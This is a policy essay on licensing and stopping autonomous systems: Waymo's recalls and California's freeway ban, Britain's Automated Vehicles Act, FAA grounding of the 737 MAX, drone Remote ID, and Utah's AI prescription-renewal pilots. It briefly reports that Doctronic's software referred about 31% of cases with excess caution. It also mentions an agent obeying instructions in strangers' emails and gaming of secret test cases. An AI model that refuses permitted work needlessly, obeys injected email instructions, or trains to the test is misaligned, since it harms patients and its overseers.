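California revised its permit rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced closer oversight and permission to test and deploy heavier vehicles, including freight trucks.

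California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since 1 July. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation can tell the remote operator that a notice will follow, and then sends the notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV investigates and decides whether the company must fix anything. If the company can't, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

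This process resembles a traffic ticket, but the DMV can't simply copthe points system it uses for human drivers. If a company ran 4,000 cars and each earned one notice a year, the company would receive about eleven notices a day, enough to disqualify any human driver within a week. The DMV therefore has to compare the number of notices with the distance driven, and look for the same mistake in different cars.

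Some dangers require action before an investigation can take place. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) describes a power to order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, for example when firefighters need a street clear. Authorities cannot reach thousands of human drivers that quickly, but a robotaxi company already has a connection to every car. The order affects only one area, so passengers elsewhere can finish their journeys.

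### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its robotaxis drove past freeway ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

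Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. On 8 June it decided to recall the driving system on 3,871 vehicles, all of which had the defect. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. By 29 June, 13 days after installation began, every car capable of driverless operation had the update. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to thousands of owners and waits for them to visit a dealer, which some never do.

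The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the ban would last until the company showed that it had taken effective corrective action. The DMV pointed out that the new incidents had happened after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets, although the order covered only California, as Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its cars continued to carry passengers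 on ordinary streets.

The freeway ban was much narrower than the Cruise suspension. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If even half of that reduction is real, shutting down the whole service would have put passengers at greater risk by sending them to human-driven taxis. The ban removed the known danger and let the cars keep carrying passengers on city streets.

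Waymo filed two more federal recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned how the cars respond to police directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo had already finished an update to fix this on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on a lasting correction.

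A recall may not fix a fault even when every affected car is updated. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) described cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had already updated all the affected vehicles. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported violations had happened after Waymo installed it. Checking whether such a correction works requires testing how the cars behave around school buses, as well as counting how many have been updated.

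### Britain separates the car, the company and the operator

A California permit combines approval of the technology with permission for a company to use it. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates the two. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that Parliament based the Act on a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission.

The government first authorises the vehicle, if it can drive itself safely and legally without a human monitoring it. An authorisation can name individual vehicles or cover every vehicle of a type. The description of a type has to be precise enough for the safety assessment to apply equally to any vehicle that fits it, so a manufacturer that changed the sensors on later cars might need a new authorisation for them.

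Each authorisation also names a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how the vehicle drives while the authorisation lasts. This company will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. In certain circumstances, the Act also makes it an offence to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold information from them. This offence targets conduct like Cruise's written report to NHTSA.

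Some authorised cars will still carry a person who can take over. Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this person the "user-in-charge" when the self-driving feature is on and they are in a position to control the car but are not doing so. If the car runs a red light in that mode, the user-in-charge will generally not be guilty of an offence. They will still have duties that don't depend on the driving, such as making sure the car is insured.

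A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so its journeys need a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems along the way. Suppose a taxi firm buys self-driving cars from a manufacturer. If the cars run red lights because of a software fault, the manufacturer is responsible as the self-driving entity. If a car stalls on a railway crossing and nobody in the taxi firm's control room notices, the firm is responsible as the operator. One company can hold both roles, as Waymo does in practice in California.

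This separation lets the authorities choose whom to stop. Suspending one taxi firm's licence would leave other firms free to run the same type of car, while suspending the authorisation would stop all of them. But it won't always be clear who is responsible for a failure. If a car signals the control room for help with a situation it can't handle and receives bad advice, the manufacturer and the taxi firm may each blame the other.

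Most of this has not yet taken effect. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but Part 2 is not yet in force, and the government aims to implement the Act in 2027 (*Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*). In February 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) described the framework as still dependent on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act.

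Two parts of the Automated Vehicles Act have started early. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May, although Digital Policy Alert notes that the section on civil penalties for breaking them did not take effect with them.

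### Faults that every copy shares

Permission to drive moved from the individual driver to the company running the fleet mainly because a fault in driving software affects every car that runs it. An inspector can find a worn brake by examining one car, and taking that car off the road removes the danger. But if the DMV had cancelled only the registration of the Cruise car that dragged the woman, the rest of the fleet would have kept the same faulty response to a similar crash.

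Inspecting cars one at a time would also have had almost no chance of finding the fault. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A single car driving 100 miles a day would take about 274 years to cover even 10 million miles. A fleet of 950 such cars would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years. A fault too rare to show up in any one car can therefore injure people regularly across a fleet, and only someone with records from all the cars is likely to notice it.

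Shared software also lets a robotaxi company correct a mistake in every car within days, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't stop other drivers from making it. But an update can introduce a new fault just as quickly. Installing it on a few supervised cars first, as Cruise did with its correction, limits the damage from a bad update, though those cars may never encounter a situation that arises once in 10 million miles.

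Some faults, such as a cracked sensor or a bald tyre, affect only one robotaxi. For this reason, California's driverless cars still need registration plates, just as each aircraft has its own certificate in addition to the approval of its design. Plates also help police identify which car to impound and investigators find the right recording after a crash.

The same division applies to the bicycle shop's purchasing agent. A model that follows instructions in strangers' emails is like the faulty driving software, and a $50,000 card limit is more like the worn brake.

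Fleet permits depend on control that AI developers often lack. Waymo knew which cars needed the June update because it owned all of them and had records of their software, and it could keep them off freeways while it worked on a correction. A company that ran 10,000 identical purchasing agents on its own computers would have similar control, and a regulator could give it a similar permit. The developer of an open-weight model would lack that control, since it may not even know who has downloaded a copy.

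## Aircraft and drones: certificates for the design, the machine and the pilot

A robotaxi company can hold one permit for its whole fleet, but each airliner needs its own certificate, and its design, factory, pilots and airline each need separate approval. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues all of these certificates and can suspend any of them. Small drones are too cheap and numerous to regulate this way, so the FAA relies mainly on registration, a written test and a radio signal that works like a number plate.

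### From the drawing to the airline

A new airliner first needs a type certificate, which approves the design of the aircraft and all its parts. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate to build copies. The FAA's *Production Certificates* explains that the agency audits the factory and its quality system, then lists the products the factory may build. Finally, each finished aircraft gets an airworthiness certificate. According to the FAA's *Certification*, this means that the aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition to fly safely.

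As with cars, a design mistake affects every aircraft built to that design, while a forgotten bolt endangers only one. The production certificate addresses mistakes that affect some aircraft but not all, such as a bad batch of metal that affects a month's output.

The aircraft also carries a registration mark that can be traced to its owner. Pilots need a certificate, with a separate rating for each type of large jet they command. The airline needs an operating certificate, which the FAA issues after examining its maintenance, training and management.

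| Certificate | Attached to | Effect when the FAA suspends it |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | No aircraft of that design may fly |
| Production certificate | The factory | The manufacturer may not build aircraft under its own quality system |
| Airworthiness certificate | The individual aircraft | That aircraft stays on the ground |
| Registration | The aircraft and its owner | That aircraft may not fly until someone registers it properly |
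| Pilot certificate | The person | That pilot may not fly any aircraft |
| Operating certificate | The airline | The airline stops flying, but another airline could use its aircraft |

Other countries certify the aircraft on their own registers. The FAA can't cancel a Canadian airliner's certificate, but it can keep the aircraft out of American airspace.

The FAA delegates some of the checking. Boeing has a unit of employees who represent the agency, and for years they issued airworthiness certificates for aircraft that Boeing had built.

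### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported that dozens of countries had already grounded it while the FAA was still vouching for the aircraft. The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), took effect immediately. Aircraft in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again, though airlines could get special permits to fly them empty to storage.

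In 1979 the FAA had grounded another airliner, the DC-10, by suspending its type certificate. The 2019 order instead prohibited anyone from operating a MAX in the United States, and American airlines from operating one anywhere. A pilot who disobeyed risked a fine of up to $1,466 per flight or the loss of their certificate, and an airline could lose its operating certificate. The fine was small for an airline pilot, but losing the certificate would have ended their career. The FAA therefore enforced a decision about a design by threatening the certificates of the pilots and airlines that flew it.

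The grounding lasted 20 months. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes how Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight control computers at once, and how the agency tested the changes with crews from four airlines. When the FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, it required airlines to modify each existing aircraft before flying it again. The FAA also had to approve each U.S. airline's new pilot training.

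### Who signs for each aircraft

On 26 November 2019, with the MAX still grounded, the FAA told Boeing that the agency would issue all airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft itself. Boeing had kept building aircraft it couldn't deliver, and an analyst quoted by Fortune (2019) expected 386 to be in storage by the end of the year. The FAA said it hadn't considered a backlog of this size when it gave Boeing's employees the power to approve aircraft. The conditions for returning that power included "fully functional quality control and verification processes" and a stable delivery process, the trade publication AIN (2019) reported.

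Airlines usually pay much of an aircraft's price on delivery, so withholding an aircraft's certificate delays that payment to the manufacturer. The FAA could do this one aircraft at a time. Suspending Boeing's production certificate would have been much less targeted and would have affected thousands of workers, as well as airlines that had done nothing wrong.

Inspecting every new aircraft did not prevent the next serious failure. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), records minor injuries to eight people. Boeing had left out four bolts, and investigators also named inadequate FAA oversight as a contributing factor, according to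 AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report*.

The aircraft was new, and the FAA had kept the power to issue certificates since 2019, so one of its own inspectors had presumably certified it. But the finished cabin wall hides the door plug, so an inspector who arrives at the end of production can check the paperwork and test the systems without seeing the bolts.

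The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) put the first round of required inspections at four to eight hours per aircraft. The agency approved a more thorough inspection on 24 January, and each aircraft could return to service after passing it. The 2019 grounding lasted far longer because Boeing had to redesign something that every MAX shared, so inspecting aircraft individually could not have cleared them.

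The agency also used its authority over the factory by refusing to let Boeing expand MAX production, and an audit found problems with how Boeing controlled its manufacturing and handled parts. In October 2025 the FAA raised the monthly limit from 38 aircraft to 42 (Yamat and Funk, 2025). AviationPros reported a further increase to 47 after another review of the production lines. A cap limits the manufacturer's income but lets it keep supplying airlines, and the regulator can raise the cap gradually.

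Boeing regained in stages the power to issue certificates. According to the FAA (2025), Boeing and the agency began certifying some MAX aircraft and some 787s in alternate weeks on 29 September 2025. The 787 is a larger model, and the FAA had taken over its certification in 2022. Both teams were checking aircraft from the same factories, so the FAA could compare their findings. After eight months it judged the findings comparable, and it let Boeing certify all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

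This comparison is good evidence that Boeing's team was about as strict as the government's, but weaker evidence that either team found every defect, since both could miss a problem with a bolt hidden behind a wall. The FAA's better argument is that its inspectors can now spend more time watching earlier stages of assembly, when such mistakes are still visible.

### Drones without airworthiness certificates

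At 47 a month, Boeing would build 564 MAX aircraft a year, few enough for an inspector to visit each one. The United States had about 2.4 million drones at the end of 2022, according to FAA estimates in *Drones* (2024), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report. Hobbyists owned about 1.7 million of them.

The FAA lets most small drones fly without a type certificate or an airworthiness certificate, and limits the damage they can do by restricting how people use them. A drone must generally stay below 400 feet and within sight of its operator. Anyone flying for a business under Part 107, the rule for drones under 55 pounds, needs a remote pilot certificate, which requires a written test but no flight test. Hobbyists take only a short online test.

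Owners must register their drones, except those that weigh 0.55 pounds or less and are flown only for recreation. A business registers each drone separately, but a hobbyist can put one registration number on all of theirs. The hobbyist's number identifies the person responsible but not the specific drone.

A number on the casing also cannot be read from the ground. Remote ID, which the FAA adopted in January 2021, makes a drone broadcast an identifier, its position and its speed by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver can pick up the signal. A drone with built-in Remote ID also broadcasts its operator's current location, while an add-on module broadcasts the takeoff location instead. Drones without either may fly in designated areas, such as some model aircraft fields. The FAA wanted drones to report over the internet as well, but dropped this because of technical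 difficulties.

Compliance is hard to measure because a count of Remote ID signals misses the drones that don't broadcast one. A researcher would need radar or cameras to find them. Operators had to comply by 16 September 2023, but that month the FAA acknowledged that doing so on time might be "difficult or impossible" for many of them, and said it might overlook violations for another six months. Compliance should be higher among new drones because manufacturers have had to build the signal in since late 2022, though someone who assembles a drone from parts can still leave it out.

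### Forty-eight hours to find an owner

Many police forces couldn't use the signals. The state, local and tribal forces that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID and had received no guidance from the FAA on using it. The FAA keeps owners' names private, so an officer who picked up an identifier had to ask one of the agency's law enforcement agents to look up the owner. The agents typically replied within 48 hours. In January 2024 there were 25 of them nationwide, or one for roughly 97,000 drones, and they also worked on cases such as drug smuggling.

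All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said that relying on these agents would significantly delay their response. A typical consumer drone can fly for about half an hour on one battery, so its operator would usually be gone by then. The operator's location is more immediately useful than their name, because an officer can walk over and speak to them.

Access has since improved. GAO records that by January 2026 the FAA had built an interface that parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) may use to look up registrations. The Department of Justice chose not to take part. In March the FAA showed police at a conference how to use an application that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. GAO still lists its recommendation on DHS's own police application as open, although DHS had expected to finish that work by August 2025.

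Even with better access, someone with the right equipment can transmit a false identity, because the rule doesn't require a cryptographic signature on the broadcast. An officer who finds the registered owner may also still have to prove who was flying.

### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Part 107 requires someone to watch the drone. A company that wants to deliver parcels across a city needs an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new rule, Part 108, to make such flights routine.

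The proposed Part 108 would regulate drones more like robotaxis. According to the drone software company AirData, it is for organisations, whereas Part 107 is for individual pilots, and it would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds. The organisation would hold the permission and be responsible for its staff, who would not need pilot certificates. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted standards instead of obtaining type certificates.

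The most disputed part is who gives way. Drones must currently yield to aircraft with people on board. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that did not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. Drone companies can more easily avoid aircraft that broadcast their position, but the owners of older private aircraft would have to buy equipment or accept a greater duty to look out for drones. The news site DroneXL (2026) attributes the FAA's failure to meet a presidential deadline of 1 February 2026 to this dispute.

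The FAA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 10 July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still there on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress.

### Aircraft certificates and AI agents

Layered certificates, like Britain's separate permissions for self-driving cars, would let a regulator of AI agents match its response to the fault. The bad software justified grounding every Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, while the missing bolts in 2024 called for checking aircraft one by one.

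Software would not need the production certificate, which exists because a factory can make a bad copy of a good aircraft. A computer can copy a model exactly, and anyone with access to the files can confirm within minutes that they match the approved version. The agent's settings would need more attention than an aircraft's condition does, because the bicycle shop's owner can change them in seconds, while airline mechanics work more slowly and sign for their changes.

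The MAX order's provision for aircraft in flight would also be worth copying. If an authority stopped the shop's agent after the agent paid for 200 inner tubes but before it recorded the order, the owner might buy them again. A good stop order would let an agent finish or cancel its current transaction, unless that transaction was itself the danger, and forbid it to start another.

Remote ID suggests that an agent identifier should include information the recipient can use immediately. A supplier who receives a strange order would find a working phone number for the shop more useful than a registration number that takes two days to look up.

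Police can see or hear a drone that broadcasts nothing, follow it and seize it when it lands. An airliner is even easier to control because it needs a runway, fuel and air traffic controllers. A supplier has no comparable way to tell that an email came from an unregistered agent. Even if investigators seize the computer that sent it, the operator may already have started a copy of the agent on another one.

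## Medical AI: clearing a product and licensing the practitioner

Medicine, like aviation, has separate permissions for machines and people. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, while state boards decide who may practise as a doctor. AI has blurred this division because some software now does work that states normally reserve for licensed people, such as renewing prescriptions.

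### Clearance covers a design for a stated use

The FDA authorises the design of a medical AI product for a stated use. It doesn't require the software to pass a doctor's licensing exam, and it doesn't inspect every copy, though news reports often call such products "FDA-approved", which can suggest either. If a company gets clearance for software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, any hospital can buy and run a copy without asking the FDA. The company needs further authorisation to market the same software for finding lung tumours, and the hospital's doctors still choose the treatment.

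Most AI products reach the market under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer picks a similar device already on the market, called the predicate, and shows that its own device is "substantially equivalent". Both must have the same intended use. If they work differently, the manufacturer needs evidence that the new device is at least as safe and effective, and the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, excluding time waiting for the manufacturer's answers. It often accepts tests on stored scans, so many products never go through a trial with patients.

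A new kind of product with no suitable predicate goes through a longer review. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need full approval based on stronger clinical evidence. The FDA has therefore "cleared" most AI products but approved very few.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in mid-2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology. The agency had been adding more than 200 a year. At that pace, the list would pass 1,500 during 2026.

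Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 of these devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were more common among products whose makers had reported no clinical validation. Recalls so soon after authorisation suggest that some hospitals found problems that more testing could have caught. Some recalls concern minor corrections, however, so a 6% recall rate doesn't show that the FDA's reviews were poor.

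### Device identifiers and planned updates

Most medical devices carry a unique device identifier with two parts. The first, the device identifier, identifies the manufacturer and the model. The second, the production identifier, gives details such as the serial number, batch or expiry date. If one batch of pacemakers has weak batteries, a hospital can use the first part to help find every patient with that model, and the second to see which of them have a pacemaker from the bad batch.

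For software, the second part is less precise. A downloaded program must show its identifier on a start-up screen or in a menu, and the production identifier must include the version number. Two hospitals' copies of the same version can therefore have the same identifier, even if one hospital has set its stroke alarm to go off far more easily. An investigator could see which software each hospital ran, but would need the hospitals' records to tell the installations apart.

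When a device is faulty, the manufacturer usually starts the recall, and the FDA ranks it by how much harm the fault could cause. The FDA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses and the device would probably kill or seriously injure someone. A software recall is often an update, as with Waymo's robotaxis.

An update can turn a product into something the FDA never reviewed. A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the risks each could bring.

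For example, a plan for the stroke software might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner and release the new version without returning to the FDA, if that version still found at least 90% of the strokes in 2,000 scans not used in training. Teaching the software to recommend a drug would fall outside the plan and require a new application.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

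State law determines who may prescribe, so FDA clearance doesn't give software that power. In January 2026 Utah announced an exception for Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health service. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the arrangement as the first state-approved programme that lets an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

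A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software checks for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. It either recommends a refill for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The program originally covered 191 drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah excluded controlled substances and later removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

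Utah's licensing division promised not to take action against Doctronic for 12 months for letting software renew prescriptions. The promise is in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. The office explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession", though this one is easily mistaken for a medical licence.

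The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, with notice by email. The ordinary rules on who may prescribe would then apply to Doctronic again. A doctor is normally entitled to a hearing before losing a licence, so the state can stop the software much faster than it can stop most doctors.

Companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions, or insure themselves. Self-insurance could leave a badly injured patient with little compensation if the company were young and short of money. The agreement doesn't prevent patients from suing.

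Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, and the office says the standards for those doctors are unchanged. But in the signed agreement, the state promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Once doctors stop checking every case in advance, the named prescriber could be someone who never saw the request and faces no discipline for missing a mistake.

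The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and running the system, but it doesn't specify how the company and the named doctor would share liability for an injury. Utah has since had the terms and conditions updated to clarify liability, according to slides the state prepared for the medical licensing board.

### Three stages of human review

Doctronic's software has to earn its independence in stages, like a newly qualified doctor. Utah later set stricter stages for Nolla Health, whose software diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams for it. Nolla's software starts new treatments, whereas Doctronic's only continues existing ones.

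| Stage | Doctronic, original agreement | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor checks every renewal before the pharmacy receives it | Two doctors independently check every prescription before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Doctors check every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Doctors review prescriptions afterwards, every week |
| 3 | Doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors check at least 10% each month, and every reported injury or disagreement |

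Doctronic was originally due to leave the first stage after 250 patients. Under the revised terms, each group of drugs has to reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office still has to agree. If there were nine groups, doctors would have to check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. Counting each group separately prevents a long run of easy allergy prescriptions from qualifying the software to renew blood thinners unsupervised.

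Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250 checked in each group, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 80. The later stages therefore matter, and Doctronic's second stage may be weaker than the original agreement provided. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that stage instead of checking every one.

Nolla can apply to leave the first stage only after its software has matched the doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, without missing any "hard stop", such as a pregnant patient. A severe injury must be reported to the state within 24 hours. Doctors then go back to checking every prescription in advance, which lets patients keep using the service while investigators look for the cause.

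### Results from the first five months

Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases during its first five months. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and the figure rose to 97% after a second doctor looked at the disputed ones. The software referred the remaining 28% to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend renewing 720. The first doctor would agree with about 655 of them, and about 22 would remain in dispute after the second review. The software would refer the other 280 to a doctor, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

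The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor. The second doctor reviewed only cases in which the first had not approved the renewal, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send a sample of the agreed cases to a second doctor, without revealing what the first had decided. Doctronic's software would have failed Nolla's 95% standard on the first reviews and passed it after the second.

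The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its software had gathered. If the software's questions left out fainting spells, a doctor reading its notes might not think to ask about them. The state has started an independent evaluation. According to its slides for the medical board, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that some of the disputed cases could reasonably have been decided either way.

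About three months after the pilot's launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. That is weak evidence about how the software would perform alone, because doctors were still authorising every prescription. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged harm to typical users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage.

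On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately and complained that the state hadn't consulted it. It warned that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The reviews of individual renewals would easily miss this problem, because each refill of an old blood pressure drug could be reasonable even if a doctor seeing the patient would have switched them to a better one. Utah does limit how many refills a patient can get before seeing a clinician, and a tight limit would reduce the risk.

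The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that each agreement was a "controlled test" and that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The board later formed a working group with the AI office. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

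The programme kept growing. The Utah Department of Commerce describes an agreement with Legion Health that covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as antidepressants. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the pilots also included August AI and Nolla, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Doctronic's first term was due to end that month, and it needed a new decision from the state to continue.

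Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's pilots therefore depend partly on federal restraint, which a later administration could end.

### Proposals to license AI as a clinician

The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would change federal law to let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The AI would qualify if the state authorised it to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA cleared, approved or otherwise authorised it as a device. A company would therefore need both a product review and something close to a professional licence. The bill doesn't settle who would be responsible for a harmful prescription, and Congress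 has not passed it.

David Blumenthal, a former federal health official, and Bakul Patel, a former head of digital health at the FDA, went further in *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They suggested regulating generative AI more like a clinician than a device. It would have to be suitably trained, pass tests, work under supervision and be reassessed regularly as medical knowledge changed. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), by Eric Bressman and colleagues, also used clinical licensing as a model.

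The case for licensing medical AI as a practitioner is strongest for general systems. Stroke-detection software does one task, so the FDA can compare its answers with those of specialists on a few thousand scans. A system that talks to patients about any complaint could face millions of combinations of symptoms, drugs and past illnesses. Medical boards can't test a doctor on all of these either, so they examine a sample, require years of supervised practice, and expect the doctor to recognise when a case needs a specialist.

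A licence for clinical AI could work the same way, starting with a narrow list of tasks and expanding as the evidence grew. Utah already does much of this by contract, but it negotiates separate terms with each company. A true licence would add common standards under which any company could apply. It would probably also give companies a right to contest revocation, which would protect them from arbitrary decisions but make it harder for the state to stop a dangerous product quickly.

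### California holds companies to existing licensing rules

California has taken the opposite approach to Utah's. In September 2026, PYMNTS's *California Tests Whether AI Can Cross Professional Licensing Lines* reported that the state's top consumer regulator was questioning whether companies could use AI to perform services that require a licensed human. At an event in New York on 16 November, Rohit Chopra, who heads the Business and Consumer Services Agency, said "there is no AI exception" to the licensing rules in fields such as medicine and banking. The agency is considering court action against companies that break state rules, though EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* notes that no company had been named.

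This approach needs no new register or test for AI. If only a licensed person may perform a service, a company that sells the same service through unlicensed software breaks an existing law, whichever model it uses. The state can take the company to court without identifying which copy of the software dealt with which patient.

It is hard to decide when software has started doing a doctor's work. A chatbot that explains what a blood pressure drug does resembles a reference book, while one that tells a particular patient to double the dose is acting as a doctor, and many conversations drift from one to the other. If a rule required only a doctor's signature, a company could hire a doctor to sign whatever the software produced. At 30 seconds each, one doctor could sign 960 prescription renewals in an eight-hour day. A useful rule would have to specify what the doctor must check or limit how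 many cases one doctor can supervise.

### Examining software that can change overnight

Medical licensing is based on the assumption that a doctor who passes an examination in June will know roughly the same things in July. Doctors do forget things and fall behind, so they have to renew their licences and, in most states, keep studying. But their skills change slowly, while medical software, like robotaxi software, can change overnight.

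Doctronic's first stage shows the problem on a small scale. Doctors found some of the system's referrals too cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may well help patients, but the tuned system would approve cases that the old one referred, and the 91% agreement rate applies only to the old one. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates but doesn't require a changed system to repeat the first stage.

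Regulators could address this by tying the licence to a specific version of the system. That version would have to include the model, its instructions, its drug database and the rules for referring a patient to a doctor, since a change to any of these could alter a decision. The company would record a digital fingerprint of each file, and an inspector could check the files in use against these records. If the company rented its model from a developer, their contract would also need to bar the developer from changing the model without notice.

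Software is also far easier than a doctor to re-examine after each change, because a computer can run a new version through 10,000 old cases overnight. The examiners would have to keep those cases secret, because a developer that obtained them could train the software to pass without making it better with patients. They would also need to add new cases as drugs and guidelines changed. Stored cases can't show how a patient would respond to a differently worded question, so a major update would still need a period of supervised use.

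A strict version licence would create a different danger if every correction had to wait for approval. If a new study found that two common drugs were harmful together, the company should be able to block the combination the same day. A licence could let the company immediately make changes that send more patients to a doctor, but require testing before any change that lets the software approve more renewals by itself. Changes that send more patients to a doctor would still need a prompt check, because a patient could run out of a blood thinner while waiting. For routine retraining, the FDA's change control plans offer a model in which the tests are agreed in advance.

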